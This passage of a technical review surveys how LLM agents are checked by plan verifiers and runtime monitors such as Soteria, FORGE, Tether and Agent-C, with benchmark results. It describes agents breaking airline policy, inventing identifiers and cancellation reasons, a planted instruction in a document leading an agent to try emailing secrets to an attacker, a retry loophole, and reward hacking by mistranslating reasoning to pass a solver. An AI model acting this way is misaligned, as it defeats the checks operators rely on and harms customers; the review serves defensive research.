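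The third check applies the policy rules at both end points. The plan cancels nothing on the way to `NOT_PERMITTED`, so neither rule can fail there. At `DONE`, the log contains one cancellation. The plan satisfies the age rule because it reaches `DONE` only if `hrs` is at most 24. The other rule requires an earlier flown check on the same reservation with the result "true", but the log contains no flown check. Dafny reports an error before any tool has run, so the customer's booking is unchanged. The planner then receives feedback on which rule the plan broke.

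The obvious repair is to insert the missing call after the lookup:

```
CHECK_FLOWN:  ok = check_no_flown(rid)  -> CHECK_AGE
```

This still fails. The result could be "false", and the plan would go on to cancel anyway. At `DONE` the log would show that the check took place but not that it succeeded. The plan also has to branch on the result:

```
LOOKUP:       resv = get_reservation(rid)  -> CHECK_FLOWN
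CHECK_FLOWN:  ok = check_no_flown(rid)     -> FLOWN_RESULT
FLOWN_RESULT: if ok                        -> CHECK_AGE
              else                         -> HAND_OVER
```

The other states stay the same, and `HAND_OVER` is a new end point where a human takes over, as the airline's policy requires. Every path to `DONE` now includes a successful flown check before the cancellation, so the plan complies with both rules. A check of the graph alone would have accepted the incomplete repair. Even the complete repair relies on the tool contracts, because a flown check that wrongly returned "true" would still lead to a cancellation.

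A verified plan has no effect if the agent ignores it. He and colleagues describe a run in which the model tries to cancel a booking right after the lookup. Soteria's strict mode allows only the calls that the plan lists for the current state, so it blocks the cancellation until the model has checked for flown flights. The booking turns out to be 12 hours old, and the cancellation goes through. In the looser mode, which the team used for its experiments, the model sees the remaining steps as a flowchart but can depart from them, and a runtime monitor tests each proposed call against the contracts and policy rules.

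### Results on 207 tasks

He and colleagues tested Soteria with four models on 50 airline and 114 retail tasks from τ²-bench and 43 tasks from Toolathlon. The baselines were an agent with no guardrail and three systems that check each action at runtime. An agent succeeded if it completed the task without breaking any encoded rule. Each cell gives the best baseline's success rate, then Soteria's.

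| Model | Airline | Retail | Toolathlon |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 50.0% → 60.0% | 20.2% → 35.1% | 2.3% → 11.6% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 36.0% → 62.0% | 38.6% → 45.6% | 2.3% → 16.3% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 30.0% → 70.0% | 31.6% → 56.1% | 4.7% → 9.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 56.0% → 88.0% | 46.5% → 90.4% | 11.6% → 18.6% |

With Soteria, conformance was 100% for every model on every benchmark, while no baseline exceeded 93%. The 100% figure measures conformance only to the rules as encoded, and the encoded cancellation rule accepts any insured customer, whatever their reason for cancelling.

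Some of the gains in the table may be less certain than they look, because each figure comes from one attempt per task. The team repeated the airline test five times with GPT-5.4-mini, allowing three attempts to repair a plan instead of eight. Soteria averaged 50.8% and the best baseline, a runtime monitor called AgentSpec, averaged 48.0%, with overlapping confidence intervals. The gain for Opus is much larger, but the team did not repeat that test.

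On Toolathlon, Opus completed 13 of the 43 tasks (30.2%) with no guardrail, but broke at least one rule in 8 of those. With Soteria, it completed 8 tasks (18.6%), all without a violation. Whether that is an improvement depends on how much the rules matter. For example, one rule requires the agent to read each file back after writing it, but a file can be correct even if the agent skips this step.

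Soteria also costs more in conversations, because it writes a new plan at each turn. An airline task with Opus cost about 80 cents, compared with 32 cents without a guardrail. If a missed violation costs $200, as in the earlier example, Soteria recovers the extra 48 cents per task by preventing one violation in about 420 tasks. On Toolathlon, where a task needs only one plan, Soteria reduced the cost with Opus from 97 cents to 43.

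The team also added Soteria's parts one at a time on the airline tasks. The sub-plans in the third row are verified procedures, such as cancelling a booking, that a larger plan can call like a tool.

| Configuration | GPT-5.4-mini: success | GPT-5.4-mini: conformance | Gemini 3 Flash: success | Gemini 3 Flash: conformance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plan without verification | 44% | 74% | 32% | 54% |
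| Static verification added | 46% | 80% | 32% | 56% |
| Sub-plans added | 50% | 80% | 38% | 58% |
| Runtime monitor added | 60% | 100% | 62% | 100% |

With static verification alone, GPT-5.4-mini completed one more task in 50 and Gemini completed no more, probably because the agents could depart from their verified plans. The runtime monitor raised conformance to 100% and produced the largest gain in success. The team did not test the monitor with an unverified plan, so it is unclear how much verification adds once a monitor is in place.

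Sub-plans made verification much easier. With GPT-5.4-mini, 65 of 68 plans passed within the allowed attempts, compared with 38 of 60 when the model had to write every procedure in full. The median plan shrank from 11 states to 8. Most of the remaining failures were errors in notation, which a model can fix without redesigning the plan.

### What a check of the whole plan adds

A check on each action can come too late even when it gives the right answer. Suppose a customer wants to replace an old booking with a new one. The agent books the new flight, and then the check stops it from cancelling the old one because the customer has already flown the first leg. Both the approval and the refusal were correct, but the customer now has two bookings. If the airline requires the agent to confirm that the old booking can be cancelled before it books a replacement, a verifier can reject any plan that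 has these steps in the wrong order.

Checking the whole plan also helps with steps that must happen later, such as the refund after a cancellation, which a gate can't enforce. For Toolathlon's rule about reading files back, Soteria verifies before the plan runs that every path to a successful end includes the later read. But if the agent departs from the plan, the monitor can only report the missing step when the task ends.

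The plan also gives the agent steps to follow after a refusal, and sometimes leads it to act when it otherwise would not. Without a guardrail, Opus made the change in only 57% of the retail tasks that required one, and it transferred 23 customers to a human. In one task, it identified the customer, the order and the product over 11 calls, then transferred the customer instead of making the exchange. With Soteria, it always made the required change. Opus already had 87.7% conformance on these tasks without a guardrail, so most of its gain on them seems to come from guidance rather than blocked violations. An unverified plan might have provided some of the same guidance.

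### When the plan forms during the run

A verifier can only check steps already in the plan, and many agents choose their next step after seeing the result of the last one. A coding agent may not know which file to edit until a test fails. A customer who asked for a cancellation may decide halfway through to change the date instead. Soteria handles this by writing and verifying a new plan at each turn, which took a median of 2.7 seconds with Opus. Its plans also can't loop back to an earlier state, so an agent that has to keep asking for a valid reservation number needs a new plan after each reply.

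Fixing the whole program in advance, as in Meijer's design, has a similar drawback, because an email can't add a step even when the user wants the agent to do what the email asks. Workflow graphs can change during a run, because some frameworks let software add agents or alter the transitions. Xavier and colleagues point out that the earlier verdict may then no longer hold, so somebody has to check the new graph.

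*LACUNA* (2026) describes a compromise in which the agent writes code as it goes and a compiler checks each piece before it runs. The compiler rejects code that returns the wrong type of result or uses a tool outside the agent's permissions. Code that compiles can still call the wrong permitted tool or return a plausible but incorrect value.

For the airline, static verification makes most sense for procedures that stay the same from one conversation to the next. The airline could verify sub-plans for cancelling, refunding and rebooking once, and check them again only when the policy or the tools change. For each request, the agent would then write a short plan that combines these sub-plans. The agent can still depart from that plan, so the airline also needs to check each tool call as the agent makes it.

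## Checking each action before it takes effect

A runtime monitor can check an agent's calls even if the agent departs from its verified plan or has no formal plan. Dantas and colleagues consider runtime monitoring the most mature way to enforce safety rules on agents, though its guarantees so far cover only single steps or short sequences.

### From a proposed call to a verdict

Palumbo and colleagues built a monitor called FORGE, which applies Datalog rules to each action in five steps:

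1. It records every message, tool call and tool result as an event, and links each event to the earlier ones that may have influenced it.
2. When the agent proposes an action with outside effects, such as a cancellation or an email, FORGE holds the call before the tool receives it.
3. It assembles the facts that the rules need. These come from the call and its arguments, the verified identity of the person the agent acts for, and the recorded events. If the record still lacks an event that the call depends on, FORGE waits for it.
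4. The Datalog engine derives everything that follows from the facts and the rules. With a finite set of facts, this always ends.
5. If the result includes a denial, FORGE blocks the call, even if another rule allows it. If the result includes only a permission, the call goes to the tool. If it includes neither, the operator's default applies. A blocked agent receives the reason and often a suggested next step.

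Datalog treats any fact it can't derive as false, which can be safe or dangerous depending on the predicate. If the monitor has no data on a booking, `business` and `recent` are false, so it refuses the cancellation. The agent can then look up the booking and try again. But `flown` is also false, so a rule against cancelling flown trips would not apply. FORGE's airline rules require the agent to retrieve the reservation before cancelling it. This prevents the problem when the data is missing because the agent skipped the lookup, but not when the database has no status for a landed flight.

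### Identical calls, different verdicts

Suppose a user asks an agent to summarise a vendor's document and email the summary. The document contains a planted instruction to send internal data to an outside address. The agent reads it, opens a sensitive company file, and tries to email the outside address. In simplified notation, FORGE's rule for this case is

```
deny(action)   if external_send(action) and tainted(action)
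                  and has_secret(action)
tainted(event) if untrusted_input(event)
tainted(event) if event depends on a tainted event
```

`has_secret` is defined the same way, but starts from sensitive input. The third line applies repeatedly, so both labels pass along chains of events of any length.

| Event | Tainted | Has secret |
|---|---|---|
| The user asks for a summary | No | No |
| The agent opens the vendor's document | No | No |
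| The document arrives | Yes | No |
| The agent opens the company file | Yes | No |
| The file's contents arrive | Yes | Yes |
| The agent tries to email the outside address | Yes | Yes |

The last event meets all three conditions, so FORGE blocks the email. The rule would have allowed an email to the same address if the agent had read only the vendor's document. It would also have allowed the email if the agent had read only the company file, because the rule is meant to stop outsiders from extracting secrets, not users from sharing their own. A check of only the email tool and the recipient couldn't distinguish these cases.

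The monitor can't detect which parts of a conversation the model used, so FORGE treats everything the model writes as depending on every message it received. Once the agent has read both files, the rule therefore blocks any email to an outsider, even a dinner invitation. In a small test with GPT-4.1 mini, an agent with only a written instruction against leaks sent top-secret merger plans to the attacker in all five trials. With the rule in force, it sent them in none of the trials and still completed a separate harmless task, emailing a report to a colleague.

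Shell commands are harder to monitor, because the text of a command such as `python report.py` doesn't show which files the script will read or which sites it will contact. *Tether* (Sistla, Solko-Breslin et al., 2026), a monitor from Google DeepMind, solves this by running each command in a disposable layer over the file system. It traces what the command does, holds back its network requests, and applies the effects only if the rules allow them. In one example, the agent uploads a harmless report, copies a confidential inventory over it, and then runs the same upload command again. Tether allows the first upload and blocks the second, because the "sensitive" label has moved to the report along with the data.

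Tether also errs on the side of caution by treating any script that reads one file and writes another as if it passed data between them. On two coding benchmarks, it blocked every attack within its scope, but also blocked 2.3% and 5.0% of harmless runs. The scope excludes attacks that use a database or a background process, and attacks that break no rule about data flow.

### What FORGE gained and cost

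Palumbo and colleagues tested FORGE on τ²-bench, where the main risk is an agent's own mistakes, and on AgentDojo, where attackers plant instructions in the data that agents read. In the AgentDojo rows, both columns show results with a simple extra defence that repeats the user's request after each batch of tool results.

| Result | Without FORGE | With FORGE |
|---|---|---|
| τ²-bench airline tasks completed | 74.7% | 81.5% |
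| τ²-bench retail tasks completed | 86.3% | 87.4% |
| AgentDojo attacks that succeeded | 14.1% | 0.9% |
| AgentDojo tasks completed, no attack | 83.7% | 62.5% |
| AgentDojo tasks completed, under attack | 72.5% | 63.8% |

The τ²-bench figures are averages over Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, with four attempts per task. The airline gain came mostly from GPT-5.2, whose success rate rose from 63.0% to 77.5%, while Gemini's fell from 82.5% to 81.0%. The gain also came entirely from the 33 of 150 task-model pairs (50 tasks, three models) in which FORGE blocked at least one call. Success on those 33 rose from 38.6% to 69.7%. On the other 117, it was 84.8% with and without FORGE.

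Blocking can raise the success rate here because a forbidden change usually leaves the database in the wrong final state. Of the 93 airline calls that FORGE blocked, 42 were ineligible cancellations and 22 would have added bags that the customer hadn't asked for. After a call was blocked, the agent often went on to take the correct action.

With 32 agents running at once, the median check took 0.19 milliseconds at the monitor, or 0.72 milliseconds including the software on the agent's side. The average cost of a conversation rose by less than 4%.

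Some of the encoded airline rules are looser than the policy. A customer's confirmation counts wherever it occurs in the conversation and isn't tied to a particular reservation. A customer who agrees to an extra bag on one booking could therefore satisfy the confirmation rule for cancelling another.

On AgentDojo, FORGE blocked most attacks that would otherwise have succeeded, but it also prevented the agent from completing many legitimate tasks. Its rules for AgentDojo let an agent act after reading untrusted text only if the user asked for that kind of action and the recipient or target traces back to the user's request or a trusted record. If the user says "delete the largest file", FORGE independently finds the largest file in the folder listing and compares it with the agent's choice. It also blocks the deletion if the largest file is different in any other listing in the conversation.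 Otherwise, an agent could delete the largest file, list the folder again, and then delete the next largest.

Stricter rules, which forbid all consequential actions once the agent has read untrusted text, cut successful attacks to 0.6%, but the agent completed only 33.2% of the harmless tasks. Tracing individual arguments nearly doubled the completion rate while giving almost the same protection.

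Even the 0.9% overstates the harm. It represents 43 of 4,745 attacked runs, and in 33 of those 43 the benchmark counted an attempt that FORGE had blocked. In the other ten, the agent recommended the attacker's hotel in its final message, which FORGE doesn't check.

Whether this protection is worth the lost tasks depends on how common attacks are. On these figures, if one run in a thousand is under attack, a successful attack would have to do about 1,600 times as much harm as an unfinished task for FORGE to prevent as much harm as it causes. That could be true of an agent with access to merger plans, but it is unlikely for one that recommends hotels.

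An overly strict rule can also block legitimate work when nobody is attacking. Palumbo and colleagues had a model translate the airline policy into Datalog five times and ran each version 15 times on held-out tasks. The handwritten rules and two of the translations passed all 15 runs, but the worst translation passed only ten. Most failures were wrongly blocked cancellations. Some rules required a covered reason for every cancellation, although the policy requires one only when the customer relies on insurance. The recorded conversations used to test the translations contained no cancellation that should have gone through, so a rule that blocked every cancellation would have passed.

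### Other ways to check a call

Monitors differ in what they can do about a violation. A rule in *AgentSpec* (2025) has a trigger, some conditions and a response. For example, when an agent tries to make a payment (the trigger) and the amount is above a limit (the condition), the monitor requests the user's confirmation (the response). An airline could use such a rule to let small refunds through and send large ones to a person.

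*VeriGuard* (2025) does most of the formal work before deployment. A model turns a written safety request into policy code and formal constraints, and a verifier proves that the code meets the constraints. At runtime, the code checks each action and can block it, end the task, or help the agent revise its plan.

Rashie (2026), in *Type-Checked Compliance*, proposes going further for financial agents by letting a trade proceed only if Lean can prove that it complies with the firm's rules. The paper describes a design and reports no test with an agent. Its checking time of about five microseconds comes from Amazon's work on Cedar and measures how fast a model written in Lean evaluates a request, so it doesn't show how quickly Lean could prove that a trade complies.

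Missing facts become a problem again with an SMT solver. *Solver-Aided Verification of Policy Compliance in Tool-Augmented LLM Agents* (Winston, Winston and Just, 2026) attached Z3 preconditions to the τ²-bench airline tools. Before each restricted call, GPT-4o extracts the relevant facts from the conversation, and Z3 checks whether the rules can be satisfied given those facts. If they can, the call goes ahead. Datalog treats a missing fact as false, but Z3 can assign it any value that satisfies the rules. If GPT-4o doesn't report whether the airline cancelled the flight, Z3 can assume that it did and approve the passenger's cancellation.

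A loosely written rule has the same effect. One early translation allowed customers to cancel within 24 hours but did not require another ground for cancelling later, so Z3 allowed late cancellations. Winston and colleagues found and fixed such gaps by hand. In the airline's rules, "may cancel if" has to become "may cancel only if", and every fact Z3 needs must have a value before the check runs.

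The checker reduced the share of database-changing calls that were invalid from about half to 29%, but the agent also made fewer correct changes. Overall success rose slightly and became more consistent. When the agent had to succeed on all four attempts instead of just one, its success rate fell by 26% with the checker and 40% without it. The remaining invalid calls could be due to GPT-4o misinterpreting the conversation, gaps in the rules, or actions that the rules permitted but that were wrong for the task.

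*Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (Kamath, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes Agent-C, a system that intervenes while the model is still producing the call. Once the model has generated a tool name and arguments, a solver checks whether the conversation could still comply with the rules if the call went ahead. If it couldn't, Agent-C discards that part of the output and has the model generate another call. Regenerating only part of the output requires access to the model's internal probabilities, so for commercial models Agent-C discards the whole response and prompts the model again. If the model doesn't produce a compliant call within a set number of attempts, the agent receives an error message.

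In one test, a customer wanted a credit card payment refunded to a PayPal account. Claude Sonnet 4.5 tried to issue the refund, even though its instructions included the rule against doing so. With Agent-C, it refused and passed the case to a person. Across the original τ-bench tasks, Agent-C raised Sonnet's conformance from 77.4% to 100% and the share of tasks it completed in compliance from 71.8% to 75.2%. For GPT-5, conformance rose from 83.7% to 100% and compliant completion from 66.1% to 70.6%.

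Agent-C also accepts rules about later steps, such as requiring a refund after a cancellation, but like any gate, it can't make the agent take those steps. If the agent tries to finish without issuing the refund, Agent-C marks the run as ending in error.

### The verifier tax

*The Verifier Tax* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026) reports a much less encouraging result. The study ran 2,970 episodes of the original τ-bench airline and retail tasks with two small open models, GPT-OSS-20B and GLM-4-9B, in three setups. In the simplest, the model called tools directly. In the other two, the same model planned a step, proposed an action, and then judged that action as the verifier. One of these verifiers also had the policy's safety rules in its prompt.

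The verifiers caught as many as 94% of non-compliant proposals, but in most settings the agents completed fewer than 5% of tasks both correctly and without a violation. After a verifier blocked a proposal, the agents recovered about 21% of the time at best in the headline results and almost never in retail. Adding planning and checking multiplied token use by 2.0 to 2.8, an increase that Sah and colleagues call the verifier tax.

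Safe success was just as rare without the verifier, so the verifier did not cause the low rate. GPT-OSS-20B completed 22.7% of the airline tasks when it called tools directly and 23.3% with the rule-reading verifier, but none safely in either case. GLM-4-9B's safe success on the airline tasks rose from 0.7% to 4.7% with the verifier. A rejection by itself also made little difference. Among episodes with a planner and verifier, 18.7% of those with a rejection but no tool error succeeded, compared with 21.3% of those with neither.

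After the verifier rejected three of the agent's proposals in a row, the system accepted the last one by default. A real airline should never do this, since an agent could get a forbidden refund by repeating the request. This weakness hardly affected the results, though. Only 28 episodes reached the limit, and when Sah and colleagues counted them as failures, the number of successes changed in only one setting, by one.

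Differences between the agents and checkers explain much of the contrast with FORGE. The success rates in this table include tasks that the agent completed by breaking a rule.

| | Verifier tax study | FORGE on τ²-bench |
|---|---|---|
| What decides | The agent's own model, with a verifier's prompt | Datalog rules |
| Agents | GPT-OSS-20B, GLM-4-9B | Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro |
| Success without a monitor | 5% to 29% | 63% to 88% |
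| Success in runs with a block | 19%, or 8% if there was also a tool error | 76% airline, 82% retail |
| Added cost | 2.0 to 2.8 times the tokens | Under 4% more per conversation |

The two studies also used different versions of the benchmark, so the table can't separate the effect of the checker from that of the agent. Kamath and colleagues come closer by testing several guardrails with the same mid-sized model, Qwen3-32B, on the same retail tasks. With no guardrail, the model completed 25.5% of the tasks while complying with the policy. DynaGuard, a language model that reads the policy and judges each call, lowered that to 9.6%. Formal rules raised it to 37.4% with AgentSpec and 53.3% with Agent-C. Agent-C's lead over AgentSpec may come partly from its immediate retries and partly from its ability to look up database records that AgentSpec's rules can't use.

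The most common violation in the verifier tax study was the agent making up an identifier. In one retail conversation, the customer was reluctant to share personal details. The agent searched for "John Doe" with the ZIP code 12345, the tool accepted the search, and the agent carried on as if it had verified the customer. That run had no verifier, but a verifier would probably have allowed the search, because it was prompted to approve every identity search.

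Sah and colleagues found violations of this type in 93.7% of GPT-OSS-20B's retail episodes. Their definition covers any identifier that didn't come from the system's own data. Read literally, this definition would include an order number the customer typed, so the figure may be too high.

The problem is still real, but checking the order of calls doesn't solve it, because the agent did search for the customer before doing anything else, as the policy requires. Sah and colleagues suggest rejecting any identifier that doesn't appear in an earlier tool result. For the first identity search, the airline would also have to accept details from the customer's messages. A monitor with a record of events can do this by comparing text, and FORGE's AgentDojo rules already check the destinations of messages and payments in a similar way. This check would have stopped the search for John Doe, though it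 might also block a customer who spells out a ZIP code in words.

A high rate of blocked violations doesn't mean that agents finish their work, although Dantas and colleagues note that this warning rests on a single study and needs replication. In FORGE's own results on AgentDojo, for example, the agent completed the task in only 36 of the 151 attack-free runs where FORGE refused at least one action.

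### What helps an agent recover

The AgentDojo agent was GPT-4o, an older model than those in the τ²-bench test, which may explain part of its poor recovery. Recovery probably also depends on whether a permitted action can still complete the task. The agent can complete it by explaining the refusal when FORGE blocks an ineligible cancellation, but has no such option when FORGE blocks an email the user wanted.

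When a check blocks an action, its message can direct the agent to a permitted alternative, if one exists. Palumbo and colleagues tested FORGE on a team of agents that needed a supervisor's approval before querying a government drug database. Without FORGE, the agents made 40 unapproved queries in 15 runs. When FORGE was used, it blocked 40 queries and told the agents which tool to call for approval. The agents got approval each time and answered all 15 questions correctly, at about 20% higher cost.

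In another case, a coding agent tried to publish code that nobody had scanned for security flaws. FORGE blocked the upload and named the scanner to run. The scan found that a search page passed users' text straight into a database query, which would have let an attacker run database commands. The agent fixed the code, scanned it again and published it. The rule requires a passing scan after the last edit, so an earlier one would not have been enough.

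Removing whatever led to the mistake can also help. One FORGE deployment gives a person separate agents for private life, work and clients. When the manager's agent asked whether Alex was free that week, the private agent's first answer mentioned doctor's appointments and stress. A judge model flagged the answer, and FORGE blocked it. For the second attempt, the private agent received only its rejected answer and the reason for the block, not the original messages. It could remove details but had no source for new ones, and its next answer gave only days and times. The judge model could still miss a leak in unusual wording.

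Tool errors seem to make recovery from a rejection harder. In the verifier tax study, agents succeeded in only 7.7% of episodes that had both a rejection and a tool error. The most difficult tasks may produce more of both, but checking the format of a call before the policy check would still prevent some of the errors. Retries should also have a limit, with a safe outcome when the agent reaches it. The Z3 system, for example, returns control to the user after three failed revisions.

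For the airline's cancel tool, each reason for a block calls for a different next step:

| Reason for the block | What the message should tell the agent |
|---|---|
| The agent hasn't retrieved the booking | Look it up, then try again |
| The customer hasn't confirmed | List the details and ask for an explicit yes |
| The customer has flown part of the trip | Hand the conversation to a person |
| No ground for cancelling applies | Don't retry; explain which conditions failed |
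| The customer has insurance, but nobody has judged the reason | Send the customer's own words to the judge |

If the last message told the agent that only health and weather reasons qualify, the agent could retry the call with "health" as the reason, whatever the customer had written. Agents sometimes supply reasons of their own. In the τ²-bench retail tests, FORGE blocked 11 cancellations because the customer had neither stated nor confirmed the reason entered in the call. The monitor should therefore ignore the reason the agent enters and use the judge's recorded decision about the customer's message.

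## Checking the steps of a chain of reasoning

A monitor checks an agent's actions before they run, but much of the agent's reasoning involves no tool call. The agent subtracts two dates, adds up three fares, or concludes from the policy that a customer doesn't qualify for a refund. If that conclusion is wrong, the agent may refuse a refund the customer was owed, and the monitor won't catch the error because there is no call to block. Software can check many of these steps, but only after something translates them from prose into a form the software can process.

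### Letting code do the calculation

The simplest remedy is to have code do the calculation instead of the model. In program-aided reasoning, which became popular in 2023, the model writes a short program and an interpreter runs it. Chain of Code, from the same year, extended the idea to programs with lines that no interpreter can run. When the interpreter reaches a call such as `reason_covered(message)`, for which no code exists, the model supplies the value and the interpreter continues. One program could therefore apply the whole cancellation rule, taking five predicates from the database and one from the model. Most agents can now run code, so both techniques are ordinary practice.

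A program written by a model doesn't always compute the answer it prints. *Solver-Like Behavior in Large Language Models as Formalizers* (Amonkar, Mohan and colleagues, 2026) examined 2,000 attempts by three reasoning models at tasks such as scheduling meetings. In 85% of them, the model started solving the problem in its reasoning before it wrote the program. Most programs still computed the answer themselves, so the extra reasoning was only wasted effort. But about 9% of the programs that ran took some or all of the answer from the model's reasoning, including 47 that just printed it.

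When the model's own answer was wrong, all 19 programs that printed that answer failed, while 32% of the 84 programs that did their own search still found the correct one. When the model's answer was right, both kinds nearly always passed, so testing the output couldn't show which kind a program was.

Instructions not to solve the problem reduced this behaviour by only about a quarter. Replacing the problem's values with placeholders, and supplying the values only when the program ran, removed 97% of it with no loss of accuracy. An airline can do the same by having the agent write `now - created_at` and having the software fill in both times from the clock and the database. The agent then has no chance to write its own estimate of the booking's age into the code.

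### Proving each step in Lean

Liu, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Safe*, check mathematical reasoning that a model has already written in prose. Their system splits a solution into steps, and GPT-4o turns each step into a Lean theorem, with the earlier results as premises and the step's claim as the goal. A second model, trained to write proofs, then gets up to 16 attempts. Each step ends in one of four states:

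- no verification required, for example because the step only repeats the question
- failed formalization
- formalized and proved
- formalized but not proved.

In one example, a shirt costs $14.40 after a 60% discount, and the model concludes that it originally cost $36. The Lean theorem assumes that the sale price is 0.4 times the original, and Lean accepts the proof. If GPT-4o had misread "60% off" as "60% of", the theorem would have assumed 0.6, and Lean would also have accepted a proof that the shirt originally cost $24.

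Of 43,652 steps, 30,809 (71%) became valid Lean statements, and the prover proved 81% of those. A proof was modest evidence about the final answer. Steps with a proof belonged to a correct solution 56.7% of the time, and steps without one 40.4% of the time. A sound step can belong to a solution with an error elsewhere, and a missing proof can mean that the step is wrong, the translation is wrong, or the prover stopped too early. A model rated 18.6% of the Lean statements a poor match for the original steps.

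Safe therefore doesn't reject a solution for one unproved step. A very small neural network reads the sequence of states and gives the solution a score. Safe combines this with the score from a process reward model, which is trained to estimate whether the steps so far will lead to a right answer, and picks the solution with the highest combined score out of five. On a set of 500 competition problems, Llama 3.1 gave the right answer 49.1% of the time with a single attempt. Picking by the process reward model alone raised this to 58.1%, and Safe raised it to 60.0%. For GPT-4o the figures were 76.9%, 79.8% and 80.4%. Safe's gain over the process reward model is small for a check that needs four to eight times as many model calls. Today's provers are much stronger and would find more of the missing proofs, but they would also prove the claim about the $24 shirt.

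### Stating what a step takes for granted

Outside mathematics, most reasoning steps rely on unstated background knowledge. *LogicTrack* (Hu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) requires the model to state it. Each step has three parts: the context (given facts and earlier conclusions), an explanation containing any background knowledge, such as "a father is a parent", and one new conclusion. GPT-4o-mini translates all three into formal logic. The solver Z3 then searches for a counterexample, in which the context and explanation are true but the conclusion is false.

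Each step's score has two parts, one judged by a model and one determined by the Z3 solver. For the first part, the model checks that the premises come from the question and that the background knowledge is acceptable, and the premises must also be consistent with each other. For the second, the step gets full marks if the conclusion follows, partial marks if Z3 can't decide, and none if Z3 refutes it. If the score is too low, the model receives the reasons and rewrites the step before continuing, so the error doesn't spread to later steps.

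This raised GPT-4o-mini's average accuracy across eight sets of reasoning questions from 70.7% to 78.5%. The share of questions it answered correctly with every step verified rose from 21.5% to 46.6%. Six other models gained between 0.2 and 4.3 points in accuracy. But on one set of reading-comprehension puzzles, GPT-4o-mini's accuracy fell from about 62% to 55%.

A further test on tax-law questions tried the two parts of the score separately and together. GPT-4o-mini's accuracy rose from 60.3% to 71.0% with only the judged part and to 73.2% with only the solver, and using both gave no further gain. So judging the premises was enough to get most of the improvement in answers. The solver mattered much more for the steps. With the judged part alone, 37% of steps failed verification, compared with 16% with the solver alone and 11% with both.

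### A valid deduction from a false premise

Suppose a customer asks the airline's agent to cancel an unflown economy booking. The customer has no insurance and the airline hasn't cancelled the flight, so everything depends on the 24-hour rule. The agent's reasoning, laid out in LogicTrack's three parts, is

```
Context:     booked 14 May, 16:10; now 15 May, 15:00;
             a booking under 24 hours old may be cancelled
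Explanation: both times are in the same time zone
Conclusion:  the booking is 22 h 50 min old and may be cancelled
```

Z3 correctly accepts this, because the conclusion follows. But suppose the database stores times in UTC, while the agent's clock runs on US Eastern Standard Time, which is five hours behind. By the agent's clock, the customer booked at 11:10, so the booking is 27 hours and 50 minutes old, and the airline pays a refund it didn't owe.

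The model might never have written the explanation. A translation that stores both times as plain numbers builds in the assumption without stating it, which leaves the solver nothing to check. Stating the assumption helps only if somebody checks it. A judge model would probably accept it, since it is true of most systems. The people who run the database know whether it is true of theirs, and they need to say so only once, when they write down the source and units of each predicate. Until they do, a monitor that computes the age in code will make the same mistake on every booking.

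When a step doesn't follow from what came before, *VeriCoT* (Feng, Weir and colleagues, 2025) has a model look for a premise that would support it, and labels the premise as coming from the question, a source document or common sense. On tax-law questions, only 0.6% of the chains of reasoning passed without these added premises, compared with 15.2% with them. A model asked for a premise that makes a conclusion follow will often find one, whether or not it is true, so the system also has a judge rate each premise. On tax law, the judge found 83.9% of the common-sense premises acceptable. For an airline, the list of premises may be more useful than the verdict, because a policy officer can read it in English and cross out the false ones.

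### What a failed formalization should count as

The three systems treat a step they can't translate differently.

| System | What a failed translation counts as | What happens next |
|---|---|---|
| Safe | A separate state | The small network weighs it with the other states |
| VeriCoT | "Untranslatable", as distinct from contradicted or unsupported | Checking continues, but the chain as a whole can't pass |
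| LogicTrack | Zero on the solver's part of the score | The model tries again; after two failed attempts, the best-scoring version goes through |

A step that the checker can't verify should count as unchecked, not as an error. In VeriCoT's results on tax-law questions, the model answered 80.0% correctly. Only 15.2% of its chains of reasoning passed the check, and 87.0% of those had the right answer. These figures imply that about 79% of the chains that didn't pass were also right. Passing is therefore useful evidence of a right answer, but failing to pass is hardly any evidence of a wrong one. A system that rejected every unverified chain would lose about five in six correct answers.

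Treating an unchecked step as a pass is worse when money depends on it. LogicTrack's last resort lets the reasoning continue, which is reasonable for a quiz, but it has the same weakness as the verifier tax study's rule of accepting a proposal after three rejections. If an unchecked step leads to a refund, it should go to a judge. If it only affects the wording of a message, the agent can carry on. But if the solver has refuted a step, the agent should have to rewrite it.

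### Choosing the right solver

Different steps suit different tools. In *Adaptive LLM-Symbolic Reasoning via Dynamic Logical Solver Composition*, Xu, Beckmann and colleagues (2025) use a model to split the input into separate questions and label each as one of four types: applying simple rules, first-order logic, constraint satisfaction (such as putting seven objects in order), or satisfiability modulo theories (SMT). A router sends each question to the solver for its type. A model translates the question into the solver's language, and after the solver has run, a model turns the output into an answer.

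The router chose the correct type for 98.0% of questions with GPT-4o and 99.3% with DeepSeek-V3.1. With three small models, its accuracy ranged from 76.8% to 97.7%. The test was fairly easy, since the questions came from five datasets and every question in a dataset had the same correct type. The router erred more often on the shortest ordering puzzles, probably because they contained fewer clues to the type.

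When the router picks the wrong solver, the system usually gets the answer wrong. With GPT-4o, the system answered 92.1% of the questions correctly, but only 29.0% when a random choice replaced the router. If a random choice among four solvers is right a quarter of the time, those figures imply that the system solved only about 8% of the questions it sent to the wrong solver. At 98% routing accuracy, routing mistakes would lower overall accuracy by less than two percentage points.

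Translation was a bigger problem than routing. DeepSeek-V3.1 was the better router, yet it reached only 73.4%, mostly because it wrote code that the solvers couldn't parse. GPT-4o's remaining errors came mainly from writing programs that ran but mistranslated the problem, or from misreading the solver's output when reporting the answer. Newer models should write fewer invalid programs, but a valid program can still mistranslate the problem.

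The four types also leave out questions that no solver can answer, such as the one about the sick child, so a router for the airline would need a fifth route, to a judge. For fixed procedures such as cancelling, the airline doesn't need a router, because the designer can assign each predicate to its tool in advance.

### What a reward for passing teaches

Checks on reasoning can also help to train a model. In reinforcement learning, the model produces many answers, something scores them, and training makes the high-scoring behaviour more likely. If the model is rewarded when a solver accepts its answer, it learns to write things that the solver accepts, which it can do either by reasoning soundly or by mistranslating its reasoning into formal statements that pass the check.

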